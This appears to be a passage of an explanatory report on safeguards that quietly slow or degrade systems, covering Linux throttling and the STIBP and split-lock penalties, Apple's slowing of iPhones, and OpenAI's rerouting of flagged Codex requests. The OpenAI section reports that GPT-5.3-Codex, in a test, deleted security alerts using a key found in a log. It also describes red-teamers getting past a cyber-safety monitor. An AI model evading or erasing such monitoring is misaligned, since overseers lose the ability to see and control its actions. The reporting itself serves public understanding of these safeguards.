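The kernel now also offers a burst allowance, which can reduce the harm without removing the limit. It lets a container save unused quota up to a set amount and use it later. In the earlier example, an allowance of 40 ms would let the program work for 80 ms in the first period, and the answer would go out after 340 ms instead of 440 ms. According to the kernel documentation, bursting increases interference with other programs on the machine. The allowance is zero by default, and Alibaba Cloud leaves it off for individual containers until the customer enables it. Two further counters record how often a container bursts and for how long.

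Uber assigned containers to particular cores instead of giving them a quota. Twitter changed its kernel so that a container could never use more cores at once than its quota allowed, which prevented it from using up its quota in a few milliseconds. In experiments, this roughly halved the cost of a typical service with too many threads. The drawback is that a container that sits idle for the first half of a period can't make up the unused time in the second half.

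Kernel developers are still reworking the throttling code, most recently in *sched/fair* (Nayak, 2026). Guidance for users remains divided. Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* (version 1.36) treats both requests and limits as optional. But Kubernetes reserves its highest service class for containers whose limits equal their requests, and it removes these containers last when a machine runs short of resources. Engineers who want that protection for a critical service therefore have to accept the risk of throttling.

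Grafana Labs' *Strategies for assigning CPU requests and limits to containers* advises setting requests on every container and limits only in some cases. Its companion page, *CPU throttling*, warns that throttling is common even when processor use looks low in charts.

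## Two Linux safeguards that slowed programs

Processor limits slow only the containers that engineers choose to limit, but two safeguards in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, slowed programs on ordinary computers by default. One was STIBP, a 2018 defence against an attack on the processor, which slowed programs as a side effect. The other was a 2022 penalty that deliberately slowed programs that use split locks, a kind of memory operation that can stall a whole machine.

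### What leaks between two threads on one core

Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. For example, they guess the destination of an indirect branch, a jump whose target the program works out as it runs. A branch predictor makes this guess using a record of where earlier jumps went. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the early work, but traces of it remain in the cache.

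Researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks in January 2018. In variant 2, an attacker's program fills the predictor with misleading records. When the processor then runs the victim's program, it briefly jumps to code that handles sensitive data. According to Linux kernel documentation, the attacker can measure the traces this leaves in the cache and infer the data.

The kernel can clear the predictor whenever a core switches between programs that don't trust each other. This is not enough with hyperthreading, because one core runs two threads at once and both use the same predictor. Corbet (2018) writes in *Taming STIBP*, an article for the Linux news site LWN, that one thread gets repeated chances to attack the other. Some security-conscious users turned hyperthreading off, but that can slow a machine down too.

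STIBP (Single Thread Indirect Branch Predictors) is a processor mode that stops one thread from controlling the branch predictions made for another thread on the same core. Intel added it to existing chips through a microcode update.

### How STIBP became the default

Jiri Kosina, a kernel developer at SUSE, wrote the patch that turned the mode on. In *x86/speculation*, he explained that STIBP would stay on all the time on vulnerable machines with hyperthreading, because he had ruled out switching it whenever a program entered or left the kernel. He wrote nothing there about how much the mode would slow programs. Molnar (2018) passed the patch to Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, on 23 October in *x86/pti changes for v4.20*, and gave it half a line in a short list of changes. In November the maintainers copied it into four older kernel series, so people who had only installed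 a routine update got it too.

The benchmarking site Phoronix found that several Intel machines had become much slower with the development version of Linux 4.20. According to Phoronix's *Bisected*, the first suspects were the driver that sets the processor's frequency and the scheduler. The new version contained more than 354,000 lines of new code, so the site bisected it. It repeatedly tested a version halfway between a fast one and a slow one and kept the half that contained the change, which led it to the STIBP patch.

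One set of scientific programs took 30% longer, and some Java tests took up to about 50% longer. An AMD machine showed no loss. Tim Chen of Intel separately reported a 21% drop in throughput on perlbench, a standard test with many indirect branches. Kosina's earlier benchmark results were too noisy to be conclusive.

The kernel did report that STIBP was on. The Linux kernel documentation page *Spectre Side Channels* directs users to status files that show whether a processor is vulnerable. Phoronix's *The Spectre/Meltdown Performance Impact On Linux 4.20* reproduces the line from a slowed machine, with "STIBP" among a string of abbreviations. But users had to already suspect a security measure to look there, and nothing in the line indicated that STIBP slowed programs.

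### The objection and the repair

Torvalds (2018) complained on 18 November that nobody had mentioned how badly the patch hurt performance. He put the loss at 50% on some loads. If he meant the Java tests, this was too high, because a computer that takes 50% longer on each job does a third less work per hour. His main argument, which did not depend on the figure, was that the people who cared most about such attacks had already turned hyperthreading off, so they gained nothing from STIBP, while everyone else lost performance. He wanted a default that preserved speed, with a warning and an option for those who wanted the protection.

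Kosina replied that the threat was practical. He had seen demonstrations of JavaScript in one browser tab stealing data from another, although not between two threads on one core. He also pointed out that Intel had offered neither a patch nor guidance for almost a year, and that if STIBP were simply removed, the only defence would be to turn hyperthreading off. These were good reasons to offer STIBP, and Torvalds agreed that the code could stay, but they were weaker reasons to impose it on every program. Arjan van de Ven of Intel then wrote that both Intel and AMD recommended against having it on by default, although only AMD had put this in its documentation.

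Intel's description also obscured why the mode slowed programs. Most people would take "single thread" to mean that each thread gets its own predictions. In later text that Torvalds quoted in December, Intel explained that existing chips disabled any shared predictor that couldn't tell the two threads apart. In *x86/speculation*, Torvalds (2018) called the mode "go really slow" and blamed the misleading description for letting the patch through unnoticed. Gleixner (2018), a maintainer of the kernel's code for Intel and AMD processors, replied in *x86/speculation* that the description was correct but didn't tell readers why the mode worked. Anyone choosing a default needed that explanation.

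Kroah-Hartman's *Revert "x86/speculation"* removed the patch from older kernels because of "major slowdowns". Corbet notes that it stayed in the 4.18 series, which no longer received updates. On 1 December, Torvalds accepted Gleixner's fix for Linux 4.20. It limited STIBP to programs that requested it or ran in a common type of sandbox, and switched it off automatically on machines without active hyperthreading. Phoronix's *Reworked STIBP Code Lands In Linux 4.20 To Fix The Performance* confirmed that the lost speed had returned. Molnar promised that the description of any future patch enabling such a defence would have to include performance measurements.

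### Sandboxed programs stayed slow

The sandbox, seccomp, lets a program give up most of its access to the kernel so that an attacker who takes it over can do less damage. In an article testing the repair before its release, Phoronix lists Firefox, Chrome, Docker and OpenSSH among the programs that use seccomp or can use it. The kernel already applied SSBD (speculative store bypass disable) to such programs automatically, to defend against a different Spectre variant. Applying STIBP as well made sense because these programs often run code from strangers.

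Two years later, the developer YiFei Zhu was trying to speed up seccomp and found an unexplained delay. A compile job in a container took about 18 minutes 16 seconds without seccomp and 20 minutes 42 seconds with it. When he turned off the processor defences, the difference was about one second. Zhu wondered whether the cause was data missing from the processor's cache. Cook (2020), in *seccomp/cache*, suspected STIBP and the related step that clears the predictor. The guess was reasonable, but Zhu had disabled all the defences together, including SSBD, so nobody could tell from his results which one was responsible.

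In 2020, a Firefox developer with the username lth reported in *Linux sandbox disables indirect branch prediction on x64/x86* that the sandbox greatly slowed programs that made indirect calls. Another developer, Jed Davis, turned STIBP off and confirmed in the status file that it was off, but the test still ran at about half speed. Opting out of all the automatic seccomp defences removed the delay. Mozilla made this change in Firefox in January 2024, and some of its page-loading tests improved by about 10%.

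Davis tested the two defences separately only afterwards. SSBD reproduced the twofold and threefold slowdowns, while STIBP made no difference. His processors already had equivalent protection permanently switched on, so STIBP may still have slowed programs on older chips. Even so, the bug's title had probably named the wrong defence as the cause. Davis had the evidence against it in 2020, but he couldn't rule out that the kernel was applying STIBP even though its status file indicated otherwise.

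Arcangeli (2020), in *x86*, proposed ending the automatic treatment of sandboxed programs. Even with STIBP on, a newer attack could leak data between two threads on a core and reach the kernel. Stopping that attack required turning off hyperthreading, which made STIBP useless. He called the existing default "window dressing" and argued that it reduced security in the cloud. Ordinary programs in a customer's virtual machine would trigger these defences, which slowed every switch between the virtual machine and its host. Most cloud providers therefore hid the processor setting that controlled them, which also left customers unable to clear the branch predictor.

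Cook submitted the change for Linux 5.16, writing that system owners had been given enough time to adjust their own defences. But Cascardo (2022), in *x86*, declined to add it to Ubuntu's long-term kernels until someone had checked two programs that might have relied on the old default. On older kernels, if Firefox ran in a package with its own outer sandbox, such as a Snap, that sandbox could impose the defences and Firefox could not turn them off.

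After the 2018 repair, the status file no longer showed whether a particular program had the defence. *Core i9 9900K + Linux 5.9*, a set of benchmark results, lists "STIBP: conditional", which means that some programs get the defence but doesn't identify them. A program can query the kernel for its own setting, but that doesn't help a user who has a slow browser and only the file to check.

STIBP has also been off when it should have been on. Phoronix's *Linux Landing Change To Allow STIBP When Using Legacy IBRS* reports that a kernel change in 2022 had left some older Intel systems without it, exposing their programs to attacks between threads. Developers fixed this in early 2023. The missing protection, which slowed nobody, had lasted for months, while outsiders had traced the 2018 slowdown within weeks.

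### How a split lock stalls a machine

Programs with several threads need atomic operations, which read and change a value without letting another core interfere halfway. A processor handles memory in blocks called cache lines, usually 64 bytes long. If the value lies within one line, the core can protect just that line. But Intel and AMD processors also allow split locks, which are atomic operations on a value that straddles two lines, such as a four-byte counter with two bytes in each. To perform a split lock, the processor locks the bus, the path to memory that all the cores share, and the other cores may have to wait.

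*Has anyone run into split_lock_detect?*, a forum thread, repeats the kernel documentation's estimate that a split lock typically takes thousands of processor cycles longer than an atomic operation within one cache line. A program doesn't need special privileges to cause one. Gleixner wrote that a split lock in a tight loop could turn a new multicore machine into "a machine from the 80s". On a server shared by many customers, one could slow down all the others, deliberately or through careless programming.

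Linux 5.7 introduced split-lock detection in 2020. *The search for the correct amount of split-lock misery* (Corbet, 2022) describes its three settings: "off" ignored split locks, "warn" wrote a message to the system log, and "fatal" killed the program. The default was "warn", in the hope that developers would see the messages and fix their software.

### Adding pain to the warning

Two years later, the maintainers saw little improvement. Luck (2022), in *x86/split_lock*, quoted Gleixner's comment on another troublesome instruction. Gleixner had called it wishful thinking to expect a warning to get software fixed, and said only a hard failure or an annoying slowdown would make users complain. Luck proposed a penalty for split locks and asked whether it should be a new setting. Gleixner (2022), in *x86/split_lock*, told him to "add pain to the existing warn code."

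Under the new rule, a thread that attempts a split lock must first sleep for 10 milliseconds, then wait until no other core is executing one. A game that draws 60 frames a second has less than 17 milliseconds for each frame, so one delay in its main thread uses more than half of that time, and two make the frame late.

Luck's patch, titled "Make life miserable for split lockers", entered the maintainers' code in April 2022. Petkov (2022) sent it to Torvalds for Linux 5.19, hoping that it would "hurt more" and that people would really fix their programs. The patch was also meant to keep the rest of the machine responsive.

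An LWN reader suggested dropping the fixed 10-millisecond delay and keeping only the queue, so that a program with the machine to itself would run at full speed. That would have weakened the protection, because besides punishing programs that use split locks, the delay limits how often each one can lock the bus. With only the queue, a single attacker looping on split locks would have no other program to wait for and could keep locking the bus.

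The "fatal" setting would have made the cause much easier to find, because it stops a program at the offending instruction, but it would also have made old programs unusable. The maintainers' compromise kept them running but changed the meaning of "warn", so a computer with the same setting as before now slowed programs down.

### God of War

In mid-September 2022, a player reported on GitHub that the game God of War's performance on Linux had become "insanely low". Corbet recounts that the participants in the discussion took a while to identify the split-lock penalty as the cause. One player on ProtonDB, a site where people report how well Windows games run on Linux, saw the game drop below 30 frames a second in some areas until he turned off split-lock detection. Others there had no trouble.

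The developers disagreed about who was at fault. Piccoli (2022), in *x86/split_lock*, objected to the deliberate slowdown and considered it unacceptable for a new default to break old programs that had worked. He proposed restoring the plain warning and moving the penalty to a separate setting. Luck blamed the game and suggested reporting the fault to its publisher. He also said that players could restart their computers with detection off. Joshua Ashton answered that many old games had the same fault and would never get an update.

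Dave Hansen of Intel observed that the penalty had worked as intended by bringing the problem to light, but he wanted to drop it and keep the warning. People who can fix a program probably read the system log anyway. People who run Windows games on Linux don't read it, and they can't change the game. This is a strong objection to using slowness to persuade, because it depends on players finding out what is slowing their game and then getting a publisher to act.

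Gleixner (2022), in *x86/split_lock*, wrote that the only sane choice for a general-purpose Linux distribution was to slow the offending programs, because otherwise any user could cripple a shared machine. "Attack vector prevention has precedence over broken applications," he added. Several LWN readers replied that a home computer with one user has no such attacker. Another pointed out that players may be streaming or using voice chat while they play, but they probably wouldn't want the game slowed to a crawl for that. The penalty protects a shared server far more than a gaming computer, and a distributor often can't know which of the two its kernel will run on.

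Gleixner also proposed a switch to turn off the penalty, which would take effect without a restart and which a distributor could offer in a settings menu. Piccoli wrote it, and it became part of Linux 6.2. Setting `split_lock_mitigate` to 0 ends the penalty but keeps the warning, and the default remains 1. The documentation in his patch says that the penalty can make programs "unbearably slow" and that turning it off exposes the system to denial-of-service attacks.

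In December 2022 Piccoli asked for the switch to be added to older kernels as well, and Greg Kroah-Hartman asked which programs needed it. Peter Zijlstra, who had written the version of split-lock detection that the maintainers merged in 2020, named God of War in the exchange quoted in Piccoli's reply. He doubted that software available only in compiled form would ever get fixed, and he no longer expected the pressure to work, at least for these games.

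### Who could act on the slowdown

Kernel developers could fix the STIBP slowdown themselves because they controlled its cause. Within about two weeks of Phoronix identifying the patch responsible, they changed the default, building on patches from Chen at Intel, and nobody had to alter the slowed programs. Fixing a game slowed by the split-lock penalty required at least three parties. A player had to recognise the penalty, a publisher had to accept the report, and a programmer had to rebuild an old game. The maintainers could bypass this process only by letting the player opt out of the penalty.

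The penalty leaves better evidence than STIBP, because the kernel logs a warning that names the offending program. But Proxmox's *Split lock detection*, a guide for people who run virtual machines, explains that the warning appears only the first time a thread takes a split lock, although the delays continue. The guide gives a tracing command that prints a message for every slowdown, which is close to the per-job record needed to tell whether the penalty caused a particular delay. A customer who rents a slow virtual machine normally can't read the log or run the command, because both are on the host.

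Off switches have the same problem, because users must know a safeguard exists before they can turn it off. A participant in *Poor Performance in Just One Game*, a thread on a Fedora Linux forum, points to GameMode, a tool that disables the split-lock penalty while a game is running. Players don't have to discover the safeguard themselves, and GameMode restores it when they stop playing. Apple's later switch for slowed iPhones left the decision to the owner. For processor attacks such as Spectre, the Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* now encourages administrators to choose which kinds of attack matter on their machines and to disable defences against the others to regain speed.

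## Apple's slowing of iPhones with worn batteries

In January 2017, Apple released an iPhone update that slowed phones with worn batteries to stop them from switching off without warning. Apple didn't tell iPhone owners about the slowdown, whereas Linux logs a warning when it slows a program for using split locks. Outsiders identified the cause 11 months later, and by then many owners believed that Apple was slowing old phones to sell new ones.

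### Why a worn battery switches a phone off

A battery has internal resistance, which uses up part of its voltage whenever current flows. The voltage that reaches the phone is

V = E − IR,

where E is the battery's voltage when nothing draws on it, I is the current, and R is the internal resistance. R rises as the battery wears. The phone's components need a minimum voltage, and if V falls below it, the phone switches off, partly to protect them.

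Suppose that E is 3.7 volts, the minimum is 3.0 volts, and a demanding task briefly draws 3 amperes. A new battery with a resistance of 0.1 ohms still delivers 3.4 volts. A worn one with 0.3 ohms delivers only 2.8 volts, and the phone goes dark. If the software slows the processor so that it never draws more than 2 amperes, the worn battery delivers 3.1 volts and the phone stays on. (The figures are only illustrative.)

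Tasks such as applying a complex photo filter could trigger a shutdown, according to iMore's *Apple and iOS 10.2.1 address unexpected shutdowns on iPhone 6, iPhone 6s*. Cold and a low charge make a shutdown more likely, but it can happen before the battery is nearly empty. Poole (2018), in *iPhone Performances and their Batteries*, a presentation to a Canadian parliamentary committee, mentions phones that shut down with 30% of their charge left.

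Owners noticed these shutdowns immediately. A columnist for Fortune (2016) lost a pacing app and music in the middle of a road race, and complained that Apple "refuses to come clean about what's going on." Apple was already offering free battery replacements for some iPhone 6s phones that it said had a manufacturing fault, and it said there were a small number of other cases.

The fullest account of what happened inside Apple comes from AGCM (2018), the Italian competition authority, which inspected the company's Italian offices. By April 2016, Apple was giving staff guidance on how to answer customers whose phones shut down with more than 10% charge. AGCM blamed the rise in shutdowns that autumn on iOS 10, a new version of the iPhone's operating system that demanded more power. Apple disputed this and attributed the peak in repairs to faulty iPhone 6s batteries. Excluding those repairs,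 AGCM still found that battery-related repairs rose from about 2,500 in August 2016 to more than 4,000 in September, when iOS 10 was released. The timing supports AGCM, though Apple pointed out that any major upgrade brings a temporary rise in requests for help.

### A cap on peak performance

In December 2016, Apple added diagnostic software to iOS 10.2 to find out why iPhones were shutting down. A month later, Apple added the control in iOS 10.2.1. It monitored the battery's temperature, charge and internal resistance. When the combination of these measurements reached a threshold, the control capped the peak performance of some of the phone's components.

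Apple later told AGCM that in more extreme cases, apps could take longer to open and scrolling could become less smooth. The phone might also dim its screen, lower the speaker volume or disable the camera flash. Call quality, photo quality and location accuracy did not change. If a phone needed little power management, its owner might notice no difference.

According to the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *In re Apple Inc. Device Performance Litigation* (2022), Apple acknowledged at the time only that the updates provided "improvements" and fixed "bugs". AGCM compared the January and February 2017 versions of the update notice. The first did not mention power management. The second said that the update improved power management during peak workloads to avoid unexpected shutdowns, but not that the phone might run more slowly.

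In February, Apple also told the news site TechCrunch, in a statement that Apple World Today (2017) reproduced, that iOS 10.2.1 had reduced unexpected shutdowns by 80% on the iPhone 6s and 70% on the iPhone 6. These figures come from Apple and don't show how many phones the control slowed. TechCrunch took the statement to mean that the phone now avoided surges in the power it drew, and Fortune (2017) agreed. That explanation was nearly complete, but readers still had to work out that a processor which draws less power at its peak also does less work.

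Apple's instructions to its repair network did not mention the slowdown either, so a technician examining a slow phone might know no more about the cause than the customer did. From March 2017, Apple's stores had a test that rated a battery green, yellow or red, but they used it when customers complained about the battery, which owners of slow phones had little reason to do.

A shutdown is obvious to the user, even though the phone displays no explanation. The update replaced many of these shutdowns with a slowdown, with no notice to the user.

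### How outsiders found the cap

John Poole's company, Primate Labs, makes Geekbench, a program that measures how fast a device computes. In September 2017, Geekbench users began complaining about slow iPhones. Primate Labs found no obvious cause and could not reproduce the problem. A test phone with a healthy battery would have run normally, just as the processors that overheated at 7,500 feet did in the vendor's laboratory at sea level.

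Apple said that it was similarly confused when it began receiving reports of slow phones that autumn, and that it first blamed the usual temporary slowdown after an upgrade and small bugs in the new version. AGCM objected that this account dated the slowdowns to September, although the control had been in use since January. It is hard to believe that nobody at Apple thought of the control sooner, but Apple had not told its own repair staff about it, which made such a mistake more likely.

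In December 2017, the owner of an iPhone 6s reported on Reddit that the phone's Geekbench score had risen sharply after a battery replacement. Because the phone was otherwise the same, the comparison showed that the battery affected the processor's speed. Poole observed, in a post excerpted by OSNews, that people expect an old battery to hold less charge but not to slow the processor. A single phone could not show how common the effect was, or whether Apple's software was responsible.

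Poole had the data to answer both questions because Geekbench uploads its users' results to a public database. He took about 120,000 results from the iPhone 6s and iPhone 7 and plotted how many phones got each score under different versions of iOS. He left out results from low-power mode, which slows a phone at the owner's request and would also have produced low scores. MacRumors' *Geekbench Results Visualize Possible Link Between iPhone Slowdowns and Degraded Batteries* (2017) reported his findings on 18 December.

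Under iOS 10.2, nearly all the iPhone 6s phones scored about the same, so the distribution of scores had a single peak. Under iOS 10.2.1, a large peak remained at the normal score, but four smaller peaks appeared at lower scores.

The first clue was the timing of the change, since batteries wear out over years and these two versions came out about a month apart. HotHardware's *Geekbench Dev Confirms Apple Throttles Performance On iPhones With Older Batteries* quotes Poole's conclusion that the difference was "too abrupt to be just a function of battery condition."

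The shape of the curve also suggested that software was slowing the phones. Batteries wear by different amounts, depending on their age and use. If wear had slowed the processors directly, phones would have slowed by many different amounts, such as 5%, 6% or 7%, and the single peak would have spread into a long tail. Separate peaks mean that many phones with differently worn batteries were running at the same few speeds, as they would if software switched their processors between fixed speed limits.

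HotHardware thought that Apple's throttling had "really started ramping up" by iOS 11.2, in December 2017, when the scores again formed several peaks. Apple extended the control to the iPhone 7 in that version. But iPhone 6s batteries had aged by most of another year, so even an unchanged control would have slowed more of those phones.

The developer Guilherme Rambo then found the software itself. 9to5Mac's *Geekbench developer links iPhone performance issues to battery age and iOS updates* reports that a background program called powerd, which first appeared in iOS 10.2.1, controlled the speed of the main and graphics processors. *Yes, Apple Is Slowing Down Your Old iPhone. Here's Why* (Gray, 2017) reports that Apple confirmed on 20 December, two days after the news of Poole's analysis, that it was slowing the phones.

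For the Canadian committee, Poole later used the database to compare 192 iPhone 6s results from Canada with 1,580 from the United States. The distributions were similar, which suggested that the slowdown did not affect Canadians differently.

### Planned obsolescence

Many owners already attributed the slowdowns to planned obsolescence, the practice of shortening a product's useful life so that customers buy a replacement sooner. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits accused Apple of this within weeks, and the company denied it.

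Owners could not tell from the evidence they had whether Apple had slowed their phones to prevent shutdowns or to sell new ones. The phones had become slower after an update that Apple had urged them to install and would not let them undo. A new phone solved the problem, and Apple profited from selling one. If Apple had announced the cap on performance in January 2017, when the shutdowns were still recent, owners could have weighed it against the problem it solved. By December, Apple had just been caught, and its explanation sounded like an excuse. Hidden limits in an AI model can arouse the same suspicion about the developer's motives.

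There are good reasons to doubt that Apple slowed the phones to force upgrades. A phone that shuts down with 30% of its charge left gives its owner more reason to buy a new one than a phone that opens apps slowly, so a company trying to force upgrades could have let the shutdowns continue. Replacing the battery also ended the slowdown, and it cost far less than a new phone.

But AGCM also found documents that help explain the suspicion. One listed the iPhone's life cycle first among the obstacles to a sales target in Italy, and others discussed shortening the time between upgrades through annual replacement programmes with phone companies. Until October 2017, fewer than half of the paid out-of-warranty repairs for battery problems on some models ended with a new battery. In the rest, the customer received a replacement phone.

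Apple replied that there was no direct evidence of a plan and that the annual programmes were only meant to attract customers to new models. The documents show that Apple wanted people to upgrade sooner, as any phone maker would, but not that it wrote the power-management software for that purpose.

Whatever Apple intended, owners who didn't know about the cap might still have replaced their phones unnecessarily. Apple argued that the missing information would not have changed what the average customer did. After it disclosed the cap and cut the price of a battery, about 95% of paid repairs ended with a new battery instead of a new phone. The lower price caused some of that change, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of disclosure alone, but it makes Apple's argument hard to accept.

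### The apology and the switch

In an open letter of 28 December 2017, *A Message to our Customers about iPhone Batteries and Performance*, Apple apologised for how it had communicated and said that it would never "intentionally shorten the life of any Apple product." It also cut the price of an out-of-warranty battery replacement from $79 to $29 until the end of 2018. The offer covered the iPhone 6 and later models, whatever the result of the battery test. Customers with a damaged screen might first have to pay to replace it, because technicians had to remove the screen to reach the battery. Apple later offered a credit to customers who had paid full price for a battery in 2017.

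In its open letter, quoted in MacStories' *Apple Apologizes for Poor Communication About iPhone Throttling*, Apple promised that owners would be able to "see for themselves" whether the battery was affecting performance. In March 2018, iOS 11.3 began showing the battery's maximum capacity compared with when it was new, and whether it could still support peak performance. It also turned the cap off by default. If a phone shut down unexpectedly, iOS could apply the cap and show a notice that the battery had failed to deliver enough power. The owner could then switch the cap off, after a warning that this made further shutdowns more likely.

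Apple therefore kept the control in a form that owners could understand. The notice is much like a reason code written for people, since it appears on the affected phone and names both the control and the fault that triggered it.

### What regulators and courts objected to

Italy acted first, and AGCM's *Apple and Samsung fined for software updates that have caused serious troubles* (2018), published on 24 October, announced fines of €10 million for Apple, the maximum €5 million for each of two practices. The first was pressing owners to install iOS 10 and iOS 10.2.1 without warning them of the possible effects or giving them an effective way to go back. An owner who kept declining updates would have received about 70 prompts in 16 months. The second was failing to give customers adequate information about batteries.

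AGCM imposed the first fine because Apple had set its own compromise between speed and shutdowns on phones that people already owned, without giving owners the information or the means to choose for themselves. Digital Trends describes the fine as a penalty for slowing the phones, which is only part of the reason. AGCM also found that Apple's conduct had sped up the replacement of old phones, but it did not find that Apple had designed the cap to do so.

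In January 2018, a French consumer association filed a complaint accusing Apple of planned obsolescence. According to Jones Day's *Apple Settles with French Authorities over €25 Million Fine* (2020), the consumer regulator faulted Apple only for failing to inform users, not for the reduced performance. Apple agreed in February 2020 to pay €25 million and to publish a notice on its French website for a month. The association's founders called the outcome a "historic victory against scandalous ready-to-rubbish practices" (Fortune, 2020), although the regulator had not upheld the accusation of planned obsolescence.

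The American class action came closest to treating the slowdown itself as the wrong. The trial court dismissed the claims about defective batteries but allowed claims that the updates were a "computer intrusion" that interfered with the owners' property. Disclosure still mattered to these claims, because people can't meaningfully agree to a change that nobody has described to them. Apple settled in February 2020, before the court had decided whether the claims were justified. It agreed to pay about $25 per phone, and between $310 million and $500 million in total, depending on the number of claims.

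To be paid from the settlement, owners had to swear that they had experienced reduced performance before 21 December 2017. Apple's records showed which phones had downloaded the updates, but not whether or when their owners had installed them, so people had to testify from memory about a slowdown that Apple had not told them about. The settlement administrator sent out more than 95 million notices and received about 3.3 million claims. Because so few people claimed, Apple owed only the minimum settlement amount, and the average payment rose to at least $128 before lawyers' fees. The Ninth Circuit overturned the approval of the settlement on 28 September 2022 because the trial judge had applied the wrong legal standard. *Settlement Of At Least $310M Again Approved In Apple Performance-Throttling Suit* (Mealey's, 2023) reported in March that the trial court had approved it again.

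A separate $113 million settlement with 34 US states followed on 18 November 2020. It too ended without a finding of fault, but the states accused Apple of concealment. In *Attorney General Becerra Announces $113 Million Multistate Settlement Against Apple* (2020), the California Attorney General accuses Apple of claiming that the updates would improve power management instead of admitting that they would reduce performance. In *State of Alaska Announces $113 Million Settlement with Apple Over iPhone Throttling* (2020), the Alaska Department of Law adds that Apple could have disclosed the battery problem or replaced the batteries.

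Apple agreed to maintain a web page about how it manages battery performance, keep battery information in the phone's settings, and train its customer-facing staff on these duties. The terms that California lists do not forbid Apple from slowing phones, but they require it to clearly notify affected customers whenever an update materially changes the processor's performance.

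## OpenAI's rerouting and delaying of flagged requests

In September 2025, paying ChatGPT users found that a different model was answering some of their messages, with no notice in the chat when the switch happened. Many of them had chosen GPT-4o, an older model they liked for its warmth, and the tone changed when a conversation became emotional. At the start of the month, OpenAI had announced that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It said these models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

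After the complaints, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system chose a model for each message and switched only temporarily. ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, so users had to suspect a switch before they could confirm it, much as Linux users had to suspect a security measure before they opened the STIBP status file. The substitute wasn't clearly less capable, so checking the answers for mistakes would not have revealed the switch. Five months later, OpenAI began rerouting programmers' requests too, to a weaker model.

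### Why OpenAI screened GPT-5.3-Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a model to write, run and test software. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cyber capability under its own safety rules. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by carrying out entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

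OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but could no longer rule it out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. In the most realistic test, a set of simulated networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. When security alerts stopped it from finishing one scenario, it found a key in a log, used the key to enter the system that stored the alerts, and deleted them. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack challenges in a separate test by the security company Irregular. Given these mixed results, treating the model as High was a reasonable precaution.

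Cybersecurity requests are difficult to screen because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. OpenAI allows low-risk requests that could serve either side. It restricts high-risk ones, such as complex exploitation techniques or large-scale scanning, and forbids harmful actions such as stealing credentials from someone else's system. A fast classifier first identifies anything related to cybersecurity, and a second model then uses reasoning to categorize it. OpenAI uses the results to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and to track each account's risk over time.

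OpenAI tuned this monitor to catch as much as possible, which meant accepting more false positives. Of the content it flagged in a deliberately hard set of examples, only 37.1% of user prompts and 24.1% of model responses were high-risk or harmful. These figures don't measure how often the monitor is wrong in everyday use, where most requests are easier to judge. But dangerous requests are also much rarer there, which makes a flag less reliable. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, and the monitor caught 78% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag 78 dangerous requests and 999 harmless ones out of 100,000. Only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

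The monitor also missed some forbidden requests, so a skilled attacker had some chance of getting past it. Testers whom OpenAI had asked to break it found six techniques that worked on every one of their sample requests. The UK AI Security Institute found another in about 10 hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, that technique got through on 78% of a set of forbidden requests. OpenAI argued that such techniques were hard to find and that account-level checks could still catch the people who used them. A programmer whose harmless request was flagged, meanwhile, might not know there was a monitor.

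### The name in the logs

A week after the launch, a subscriber to OpenAI's Pro plan had been using GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning. In the afternoon, it suddenly became much slower and felt very different, according to *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that a response from that evening was marked "completed", with an empty error field and a duration of three seconds. The only sign of a problem in the log entry was that it listed the model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" instead of GPT-5.3-Codex.

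This is close to a gray failure, since a program that checked only for errors would not have detected it. The log recorded that GPT-5.2 had answered, but it had no reason code to show whether a classifier, a bug or a capacity shortage had caused the switch.

The slowness was weak evidence of rerouting. OpenAI advertised the new model as 25% faster in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), so a slowdown was surprising, but new models often attract heavy traffic, which can slow them down. In a thread of the same name on OpenAI's forum, one early user found the model about three times slower than the previous Codex model and hoped it was "just a launch day issue." That may well have been the cause. The Hacker News user had better evidence, because the change came within a single day's work and another model's name appeared in the log.

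Others on the forum had less evidence and offered explanations it didn't support. One claimed that all new users had to prove their identity to use GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the system card, logged-in users had access by default, and only those who frequently made high-risk requests had to verify their identity. The same person also suspected OpenAI of secretly testing different models on its users.

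In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, another forum thread, a user had spent three days trying to get the new model in the online version of Codex. A reply blamed the identity check and complained that paying $2,400 a year was apparently not enough. Another participant noted that the model was available in the command-line version, which made the identity check a doubtful explanation. A gradual launch, a missing feature and a safety control can all leave a user with the older model.

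### The bug and the promised notices

At launch, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned developers and security professionals that the monitors might affect their work while the company adjusted them. The system card also mentioned rerouting. Programmers could not learn from either document when their own requests were being rerouted.

Some of the February rerouting was a mistake, caused by a bug that wrongly flagged users for suspected cyber abuse. OpenAI apparently fixed the bug soon afterwards, and most affected users got the model back without doing anything. The Hacker News user thought the bug might explain the switch, but later reported that the rerouting had returned even though they had verified their identity. Without a reason code, the user could not tell whether the cause was the same bug, a new flag or a delay in recognising the verification.

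A forum user passed on a message in which OpenAI promised to add notifications to every version of Codex. The notifications would tell users that OpenAI was rerouting their requests because of these checks and link to the verification page. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by late April, Codex showed a notice when it rerouted a request. It also reports that after repeated flags, OpenAI rerouted all of an account's requests until the user obtained verified access or the restriction ended. A flag on one task could then slow down unrelated work, which made the notice more important.

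### Delays with a notice

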